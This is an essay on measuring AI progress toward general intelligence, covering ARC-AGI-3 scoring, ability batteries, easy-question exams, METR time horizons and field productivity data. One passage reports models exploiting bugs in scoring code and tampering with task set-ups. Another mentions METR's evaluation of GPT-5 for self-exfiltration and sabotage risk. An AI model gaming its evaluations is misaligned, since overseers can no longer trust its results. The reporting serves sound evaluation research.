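ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 small turn-based games. The player is told neither the rules nor the goal, and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no instructions solved every game. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the AI models at launch, at 0.37%. GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, and Grok-4.20 scored exactly 0%.

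These percentages don't count games won. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report, puts Chollet's definition into the scoring by counting how many moves a player needs on first meeting a game. For each level that a model completes:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure at launch came from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needs 10 moves and the model needs 100, the model gets 1%. A score of 25% could mean the model finished a quarter of the levels as efficiently as the human, or finished all of them in twice as many moves. ARC Prize planned to stop a model after five times the human number of moves, so any completed level would earn at least 4%. With that limit, Gemini's launch score of 0.37% means it completed less than a tenth of the levels, after accounting for the extra weight of later levels.

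Six months later a model scored nearly full marks, although the exact score depended on the software around it. In ARC Prize's standard test software, or harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write between moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% this way in July. OpenAI then ran the same model with two settings available to all its customers: one keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises old material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 38.3% with these settings. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings like these, provided the settings and the cost are reported, but not software built with the benchmark in mind. In September ARC Prize began to publish both kinds of score.

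| Model | Standard harness | With the company's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3% (run by OpenAI) |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

The table suggests that the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives the software too much credit. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with much the same settings, so most of the gap between that score and 99.9% must come from the newer model. The standard harness is also a strange handicap if the purpose is to compare models with people, because a human player remembers what she was thinking a move ago. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should manage with its own notes, and the common set-up does make it easier to compare companies.

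At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which researchers had hand-crafted a software harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. The high score reflected the intelligence the researchers had put into the harness, not the model's own.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has the best evidence about what changed. Astra described each game in its own compact notation, with symbols for objects, rules and planned moves. When ARC Prize let it write code, it built tools during play. In a maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, added the rules of combat, then modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. With OpenAI's memory features, it needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many.

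That median covers only players who finished the level, and it is presumably an easier standard than the second-best of ten. Constantin adds that ARC Prize revised five metrics after Astra's launch, which makes it harder to draw a trend line. Still, ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after the machines could win, and it says this expectation was wrong.

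People remain far cheaper than Astra. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. The semi-private set has at most 110 games, excluding the 25 public demonstration games, so the run cost at least $170 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they completed. In the standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifted its score from 38.6% to 62.7% and cut the cost from $48,090 to $26,098, perhaps because a model that reasons more wastes fewer moves. With the memory features, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, "none", so it seems to have lacked memory between moves more than reasoning time.

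Companies may have trained their models for these games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July, when the record was 7.8%. ARC Prize credited stronger reasoning, but Anthropic had developed the model after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional Witness game before making a move, yet scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this is consistent with training on the genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic did. Such training is a weaker explanation for Astra's result, which covers nearly every game in ARC-AGI-3, but a Witness score for Astra would be more convincing than another run on ARC-AGI-3.

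The test did poorly as an early warning. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the spring, and Astra scored 62.7% in early September. ARC Prize describes an almost binary pattern, in which a model plays badly until it works out how a game works and then plays about as efficiently as a person. Squaring the score makes the jump look even more sudden. In July, Alberto extrapolated from the chart and guessed that models would saturate the test by the end of the year. That was about right, but by July there was very little time left.

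### Scoring a battery of human abilities

A very different approach starts from the tests psychologists give to people. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human abilities into broad groups under one general factor. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of 16 broad abilities and built ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth ten points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

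| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The profile is informative because it shows that GPT-5 had caught up with educated adults in mathematics but could not store a lasting memory. The total is more doubtful. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage would earn nine points for its speed, though few people would call a system generally intelligent if it retained nothing between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to the simple average,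 which lets strength in one domain make up for absence in another.

The total depends heavily on the weights. If memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine domains split the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 32 instead of 57. If the total were the geometric mean of the ten scores, both models would score zero. No fact about the models makes any one of these rules correct. But GPT-5 never ranks below GPT-4, whatever the weights, because it scored at least as high in all ten domains. The table is therefore good evidence that AI advanced between 2023 and 2025, but not that it had gone 57% of the way to AGI.

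The total AGI score is even more misleading when extrapolated. It rose by 30 points in about two and a half years, and a straight line through the two scores reaches 100 in early 2029. But three of the ten domains did not improve at all, and mathematics and writing have no points left to gain. Because mathematics was already at its maximum, the AGI score could not have reflected the later large improvement on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

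A deeper problem with using human tests is that they rely on abilities going together, as they tend to in people. A psychologist can test a person's vocabulary and learn something about their reasoning. Machines commonly combine strengths and weaknesses that would be surprising in a person, such as fluent language and an inability to remember the previous day. A short battery that works well for people may therefore miss whatever a particular model lacks.

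### Easy questions that models still get wrong

To look for such gaps, Google researchers collected 544 questions that most people can answer without expertise (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants.

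The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers to every variant in a family on all four tries, the same five averaged 86%. The weakest models' scores dropped sharply. One solved nearly every family at least once but fewer than a fifth of them consistently.

Some drop is inevitable, since four variants with four tries each give a model 16 chances to make a mistake. If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would answer a whole family correctly only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better, so their mistakes must be concentrated in certain questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less on these questions than on text. Vision was also among GPT-5's weak domains a year earlier, on a test with an entirely different design.

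Kelly and colleagues were looking for embarrassing mistakes when they chose the exam's starting questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries and a failure would look absurd, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often models get easy questions wrong in general. The human standard is also loose, because a question that most people can answer isn't one that any given person would get right 16 times out of 16. The gap between people and models may not last either. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that models had already made significant progress on the questions in six months, and it invites the public to submit new ones that models still fail.

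### Is there one road to general intelligence?

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. That same month, leading models still misidentified the colours of letters in a neon sign. People call this unevenness the "jagged frontier", and it makes "distance to AGI" hard to define. Distance would make sense if every system gained abilities in the same order, as children roughly do when they learn to count before they learn algebra, but models skip stages. One system may need only a better memory and another only better vision, and no fact about either determines which is closer to AGI.

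Some researchers hope to find a single quantity underlying models' uneven abilities, such as a common statistical factor behind many tests or a model's skill at predicting text. Chollet argues that the ability to learn matters most, because a system that learns efficiently can acquire the skills it lacks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares the rival definitions, observes that a system could outperform an educated adult on knowledge and still be near the bottom on the kind of reasoning ARC tests. It also warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than intelligence. Neither Chollet's definition nor the battery of human abilities settles whether AGI must set its own goals or can be a system that performs only when prompted.

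Astra is the best evidence for reading ARC scores as progress toward general intelligence. It learned most of the games in fewer moves than ordinary people, without having seen them before or being given instructions. Sceptics who said in March that models could not do this have to explain the change by September. The same model also solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier. According to Faisal, ARC Prize argues that the recent mathematical proofs drew on the same abilities as its games: finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring.

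Sceptics can still point out that every ARC game is small, has fixed rules and can be won. Real work often has none of these features. ARC-AGI-1 looked like a test of general intelligence until a specialist model with 75 million parameters scored 76% on it. Targeted training may also explain more of the later scores than anyone outside the companies can check. ARC Prize itself says that saturating ARC-AGI-3 is not proof of AGI.

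The sceptic has the stronger argument against any claim about how far models are from general intelligence, but there is still evidence of progress. A model that can work out an unfamiliar game by itself has an ability that the models of early 2026 lacked, whatever we call it.

Low scores on a new version can also mislead, because ARC Prize designs each version around what current AI can't do. However capable models become, the newest test will start with low scores as long as its designers can find a weakness. By that logic, progress would show when the designers could no longer write such a test, and that point may be getting closer. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. Its earlier tests were "easy for humans, hard for AI", but inventing new ideas isn't easy for most humans.

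## METR's time horizons: a trend line in hours of human work

Each new version of ARC-AGI starts a new scale, so scores from different versions can't be plotted on a single trend line. METR, a non-profit evaluation group, wanted a scale that could include harder tasks without starting over, so it measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used this scale to plot GPT-2, from 2019, on the same chart as the best models of early 2025.

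The chart has since spread far beyond AI research. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes investors searching it for signs that the boom is speeding up or slowing down, and AI companies competing for the longest horizon. So it matters how METR uses the time programmers take on tasks to calculate each point on the chart.

### From timed work to a curve

The first version had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. In a task that takes about an hour, the solver writes a script to convert data from one format to another and has to work out the rules from examples alone. In an eight-hour task, the solver has to speed up a program for testing stock trades by a factor of 30. A computer scores every attempt.

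METR then timed people on the tasks. Its contractors had about five years' experience on average, worked in the same computing environment as the models, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff did the tasks that take under a minute. Together they made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow worker. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

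Each model attempted each task about eight times, with tools for running commands and code. Kwa and colleagues counted each run as a success or a failure, and for tasks with a continuous score, they set the pass mark at human level.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

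Here t is the time the task takes a human. The fit gives each model a 50% time horizon, h, and a value for β, which sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

For example, METR's revised figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. Twelve hours is 10.3 times as long as 70 minutes, or 3.36 doublings. For the formula to give 80% at 70 minutes, β × 3.36 must equal the natural logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, which is 1.39, so β is about 0.41 per doubling of task length. The curve then predicts 66% success on four-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks.

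That slope is shallow, so small changes in the success rate change the horizon a lot. If Opus 4.6 solved 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, with the same β, its horizon would rise from 12 hours to almost 24. Results on a handful of long tasks could produce that change.

The slope also reflects how much tasks of the same length differ. If a model made fatal mistakes at a steady rate per minute of work, its 50% horizon would be only about three times its 80% horizon. A ratio of ten suggests that something besides length determines many of the outcomes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports, for example, that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Although GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, its chance of success on a particular two-hour task could therefore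 be far from 50%.

The horizon describes the difficulty of the task. People often mistake it for the length of time a model can work unattended, but models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do.

### Faster doubling

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates and found that the horizons doubled every 212 days, or about seven months. The 95% confidence interval, which is meant to allow for chance in the choice of tasks and runs, was 171 to 249 days.

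If the time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ d) in a year. A doubling time of seven months gives about 3.3-fold growth a year, and 3.6 months gives about 10-fold. After two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours at the slower rate and about 100 hours at the faster one.

Part of the growth came from models getting better at recovering from their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later model. In 12 of its failed runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this in two. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failed runs, perhaps because the tasks it failed were harder. METR's summary of the work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), suggests that models struggled more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

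| Model | METR's result published | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 (since revised) | about 12 h | 70 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 h | about 4 h |

The GPT-5 figures come from tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, and the Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee, and the 80% figure for Mythos Preview comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR changed the tasks in January 2026, so the last two rows are only roughly comparable with the first three.

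With the new tasks, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months, or roughly seven-fold growth a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated 10-fold growth a year, up from about three-fold before 2024. It attributed the speed to reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding successful attempts, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once that training took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November 20, 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

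### A shortage of long tasks

To locate the point where a curve crosses 50%, an evaluator needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. By late 2025 METR was running short of tasks that the leading models usually failed. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models of the time. Solving one or two more of them would have lengthened a model's horizon considerably.

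METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released on January 29, 2026, enlarged the task set to 228 and raised the number of tasks estimated to take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also fixed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. But it had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the other 26.

For about three weeks, the new tasks gave METR extra room to measure longer time horizons. On February 20, METR added Opus 4.6 to the chart with a time horizon of about 12 hours and an interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings, which is more than a year of progress even at the fast rate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the new set of tasks "nearly saturated".

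In May, METR could say only that the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The two intervals overlap so much that, on their own, they don't show that Mythos Preview was ahead of Opus 4.6. But the comparison is more reliable than the overlap suggests, because both models did the same tasks. A set of tasks that happens to suit AI lengthens every model's horizon, so Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of the trend more than any one model's horizon.

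Other evidence also pointed to ability beyond the ceiling. In April, METR reported that models working on MirrorCode had rebuilt a 16,000-line program, which would take a person several weeks. This is compatible with a 12- or 16-hour horizon, because a model can fail most week-long tasks and still solve the ones that suit it.

Longer tasks would restore the measurement, but timing people on them is expensive. If METR wanted to time three successful attempts at each of 100 tasks that take 40 hours, it would need 12,000 hours of skilled work, nearly five times the total for the original study, before counting any failed attempts. Models would also keep improving while people did that work.

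### The tasks added in November

The November update addressed the shortage partly by adding tasks with checkable answers that should take people far longer than the old ones. On these tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. METR could now report a figure instead of the lower bound it had in May.

The new figure doesn't fit neatly on the old trend line. The rise from 59 minutes in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, which is slower than the reported 3.6. Twenty-seven hours is also well inside the interval METR gave for Mythos Preview in May. The tasks changed in between and the new ones are harder, so neither comparison shows that progress has slowed. But they do show that the promised continuous scale works only if the human times are right for both sets of tasks.

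The other addition was work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes two examples. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On coding and optimisation, however, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

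The chart's 27 hours apply to work that a computer can check, and no similar figure exists for deciding what is worth building. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so AI's skill at it affects how soon AI could automate that research. As a warning sign, though, a score of zero useful designs has the same weakness as the small GPT-3 models' chance-level scores on MMLU. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so models' judgment may improve too.

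### The people behind the hours

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human times rest on "an exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers. The sample is indeed small. Excluding tasks under a minute, METR had 558 human attempts in the first version, of which 286 succeeded, or three or four successes per task. Most of the participants had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

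Counting only successful attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who failed might have needed much longer. But timing people who are new to a project makes tasks look longer. On some repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. METR therefore compares a model to a new hire or a freelancer, who has the relevant skills but doesn't know the project.

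A constant error of this kind shifts the whole trend line but doesn't change its slope. If every human time were five times too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. The slope does change if the error varies with task length. When Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, using its annotators' estimates of how long each fix would take, horizons appeared to double every 70 days, compared with 104 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks. The annotators had probably underestimated the time needed for the easiest tasks, which shortened the horizons of weak models and made the trend steeper.

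Witkin's objection is therefore strongest for the most recent part of the trend line. In the version METR used for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, most of the long tasks had estimated times. If those estimates are too high, recent growth looks faster than it was.

Even when human time is measured accurately, it may not be the right measure of how hard a task is for AI. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Ernest Davis praise the care that went into the tasks but call the premise flawed. Multiplying two long numbers takes a person minutes and a computer almost no time, so tasks that are slow for people are not necessarily hard for machines. On METR's tasks, though, the two were closely related, with the logarithm of human time accounting for about 83% of the variation in average success rates across tasks.

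Tasks that take humans longer are not always much harder for AI, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with task length. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

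This may explain some of the rapid growth in 2024, when leading models were crossing the flat stretch, but it can't explain the growth from one hour to twelve, which happened entirely above that stretch. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that no scale of AI ability has true intervals. Equal steps on METR's chart therefore need not be equal gains in ability, and a straight line shows only a regular pattern in human hours.

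### Tidy tasks and the 50% bar

Witkin also considers the tasks unrealistic, and much of his evidence comes from METR. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and have few limits on resources and little penalty for mistakes. To see how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a novel situation or the need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 of the 16, and none had more than 8. Writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

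Among tasks of the same length, each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. If that pattern held for much messier work, the success rate for a research paper at the low end of the range would be 47 points lower than for an average task, though METR had no data on anything that messy. The trend over time was much the same for tidy and messy tasks. On tasks of under an hour, success rates for both rose by about 40 points between early 2023 and early 2025. The evidence therefore supports Witkin more on the level of the horizon than on its growth.

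When METR compared nine benchmarks in areas including mathematics, robotics and self-driving, it found that time horizons differed greatly between them but grew at rates broadly similar to the original seven-month doubling. *WeirdML time horizons* reports a doubling about every five months on unusual machine-learning problems, and a horizon of 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure for the same model. Its author had no money to time people and used language models to estimate the human times, so the 38-hour figure deserves little weight.

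*How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the tasks that then separated the leading models were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, skills that AI companies deliberately train. As with ARC-AGI, practice on similar tasks can raise a model's result even though METR keeps most of its tasks secret, and even if the companies aren't trying to game the chart. A broader set of tasks wouldn't fully solve this problem. Records of real work at OpenAI and Google suggest far shorter horizons than the chart does, as Naam argues.

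Critics also object to the 50% bar. After the Mythos Preview result, Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is far from reliable, and that METR's existing tasks were hard enough if the bar was 80% or 95% success. The table of horizons partly supports him. Between March 2025 and February 2026, the 50% horizon grew 12-fold and the 80% horizon less than five-fold. Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50% horizon than GPT-5 but almost the same 80% horizon. Mythos Preview then reached an 80% horizon of about four hours, which made up most of the lag. Over the whole 14 months, the 80% horizon grew 16-fold, doubling every three and a half months.

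His complaint that there are no data at 95% or 99% still stands. The curve for Opus 4.6 can't make up for the missing data. It puts the 90% horizon at 18 minutes and the 99% horizon at 19 seconds, and the second figure is barely credible for a model that does half a day's programming. The curve is a convenient shape fitted mainly to the middle of the data, and little evidence supports its far end.

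Directly measuring the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take around 300 very varied tasks at each length, almost all of them free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score below 99%. METR expects the trends at higher success rates to be similar to those at 50% and 80%, which have been similar to each other. That is a reasonable guess about growth, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a model can run a payroll.

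Some apparent successes also turn out to be cheating. In June 2025 METR described models that exploited bugs in the scoring code or tampered with a task's set-up, although they could say, when asked, that users wouldn't want this. Software and staff now flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR publishes a horizon. Runs judged to be cheating count as failures. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* points out that a model may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly, so counting that run as a failure would understate its ability. Cheating that reviewers miss overstates it. Because there are only a few long tasks, either kind of mistake can move a horizon by hours.

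### Did the trend warn the people who knew it best?

In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, published predictions for 2026. By March she considered her software engineering forecasts much too conservative, and inattention can't explain the miss because she had every reason to take the chart seriously.

A simple extrapolation would also have been wrong. Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025. If the record had doubled every seven months from there, it would have reached 16 hours in December 2026. If it had doubled every 4.3 months, it would have reached 16 hours in about August. METR reported "at least 16 hours" in May. But Opus 4.5's confidence interval was so wide that its true horizon may already have been much longer than the estimate, in which case there was a smaller jump to predict.

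In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every three months when they looked only at models from 2024, close to the 3.6 months that METR reported in November 2026. That estimate relied on few models and had wide error bars, so they preferred the longer record and added early models to extend it. This choice was statistically sound, but it made the slower rate the paper's best-known number. They used the slower rate to extrapolate that AI would reach a horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If horizons instead doubled every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026, AI would get there in about September 2027.

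Readers who doubted the faster forecasts also had good evidence. In August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* argued that GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes counted strongly against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress whose curve put the figure at four hours by the end of 2025. He couldn't see how any model would reach four hours that year, and he was right, as Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes. Mythos Preview then reached about four hours, a little over four months later than the *AI 2027* curve had projected.

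The chart was a good guide to the direction of progress but not to its timing. You can't tell from a steady trend that it is about to steepen, and with intervals this wide, months can pass before anyone is sure that it has. METR also publishes horizons only for public models, and not for all of them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a speed-up among unreleased models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised by how many people, including METR's team, had not expected it. Cotra took the assessment to mean that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

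Time horizons have been used to judge safety, mostly as reassurance. In August 2025 METR evaluated whether GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe by improving itself, copying itself out of human control or sabotaging an AI company, and concluded that this was unlikely. GPT-5's horizon of about two hours fits that conclusion, because such schemes would presumably take a person much longer. A result of "at least 16 hours" isn't reassuring in the same way, because it sets no upper limit on what the model can do.

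## Field data: do test scores predict real work?

METR wrote its tasks so that a computer could score them. Ordinary work isn't limited to tasks that can be scored, so the benchmark curves need checking against it.

One way to get closer is to test models on the kind of work professionals are paid to do. The Vals Index combines tests of finance, coding, legal and tax work, and weights each field by its share of US GDP. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* gives the scores at Argon's launch at the end of September 2026: 68.9% for Argon, 67.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 63.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Argon's score doesn't mean it can do 69% of the work in those fields, because the weights reflect how large each field is, not how much of its work the tests cover. Argon also led on AutomationBench, which tests whether models can carry out business tasks from start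 to finish, but it scored only 51.3%, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*.

These are still tests, so somebody chose the tasks and decided what counts as a good answer. Field data comes from work that people needed done anyway.

### Two trials with working programmers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with sixteen experienced developers. They listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, stresses that the developers thought AI was speeding them up. The models in the trial are long out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust what people say about their own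 speed.

At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about half of the hour-long tasks in METR's tests. The slow-down is consistent with that result, because a model that can do a newcomer's job may still not help someone who has known the code for years, if explaining the task and checking the answer take longer than doing the work themselves.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more (METR 2026). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and Bowley objects to posts that presented the 18% as a proven gain.

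METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. Developers who did other work while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

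A few missing tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. If he withholds the 20-hour task from a trial, the trial finds no effect, although AI would have cut his total from 38 hours to 20. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to account for the missing tasks and developers. With assumptions that deliberately favour AI, its estimate of the speed-up rises from about 6% to about 20%. But nobody timed the missing tasks, so the real figure could be even higher.

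METR thinks AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, though it can't say by how much. The change from slowing them down to probably speeding them up fits the rise in time horizons over the same period. The sizes of the two changes aren't comparable, because the trials measure a person working with AI, while a time horizon describes AI working alone.

### Records from inside OpenAI and Google

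Companies can observe AI working alone on real tasks, and OpenAI has published the most detail. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) described how an AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. An update on November 18, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives these estimates of how often agents completed a task on their own:

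| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates depend heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

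Benchmark tasks stay the same, but here researchers chose different tasks each month. OpenAI warned that this may explain part of the gain, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers who learn which tasks agents do well will hand over more of them, and the success rate will rise even if the model stays the same. But as researchers come to trust the agents, they may also hand over harder tasks, which would lower the rate.

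The amount of help an agent got also matters. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same report, it said that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The two statements are compatible because the intern works under human direction, but the claim about tasks lasting days is little evidence of what agents can do alone. Outsiders can't check any of this, because OpenAI holds the records and runs the classifier.

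Google has published less. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although AI is automating some parts of it. Google also released success rates by task length, but for only one period, so they cannot show a trend.

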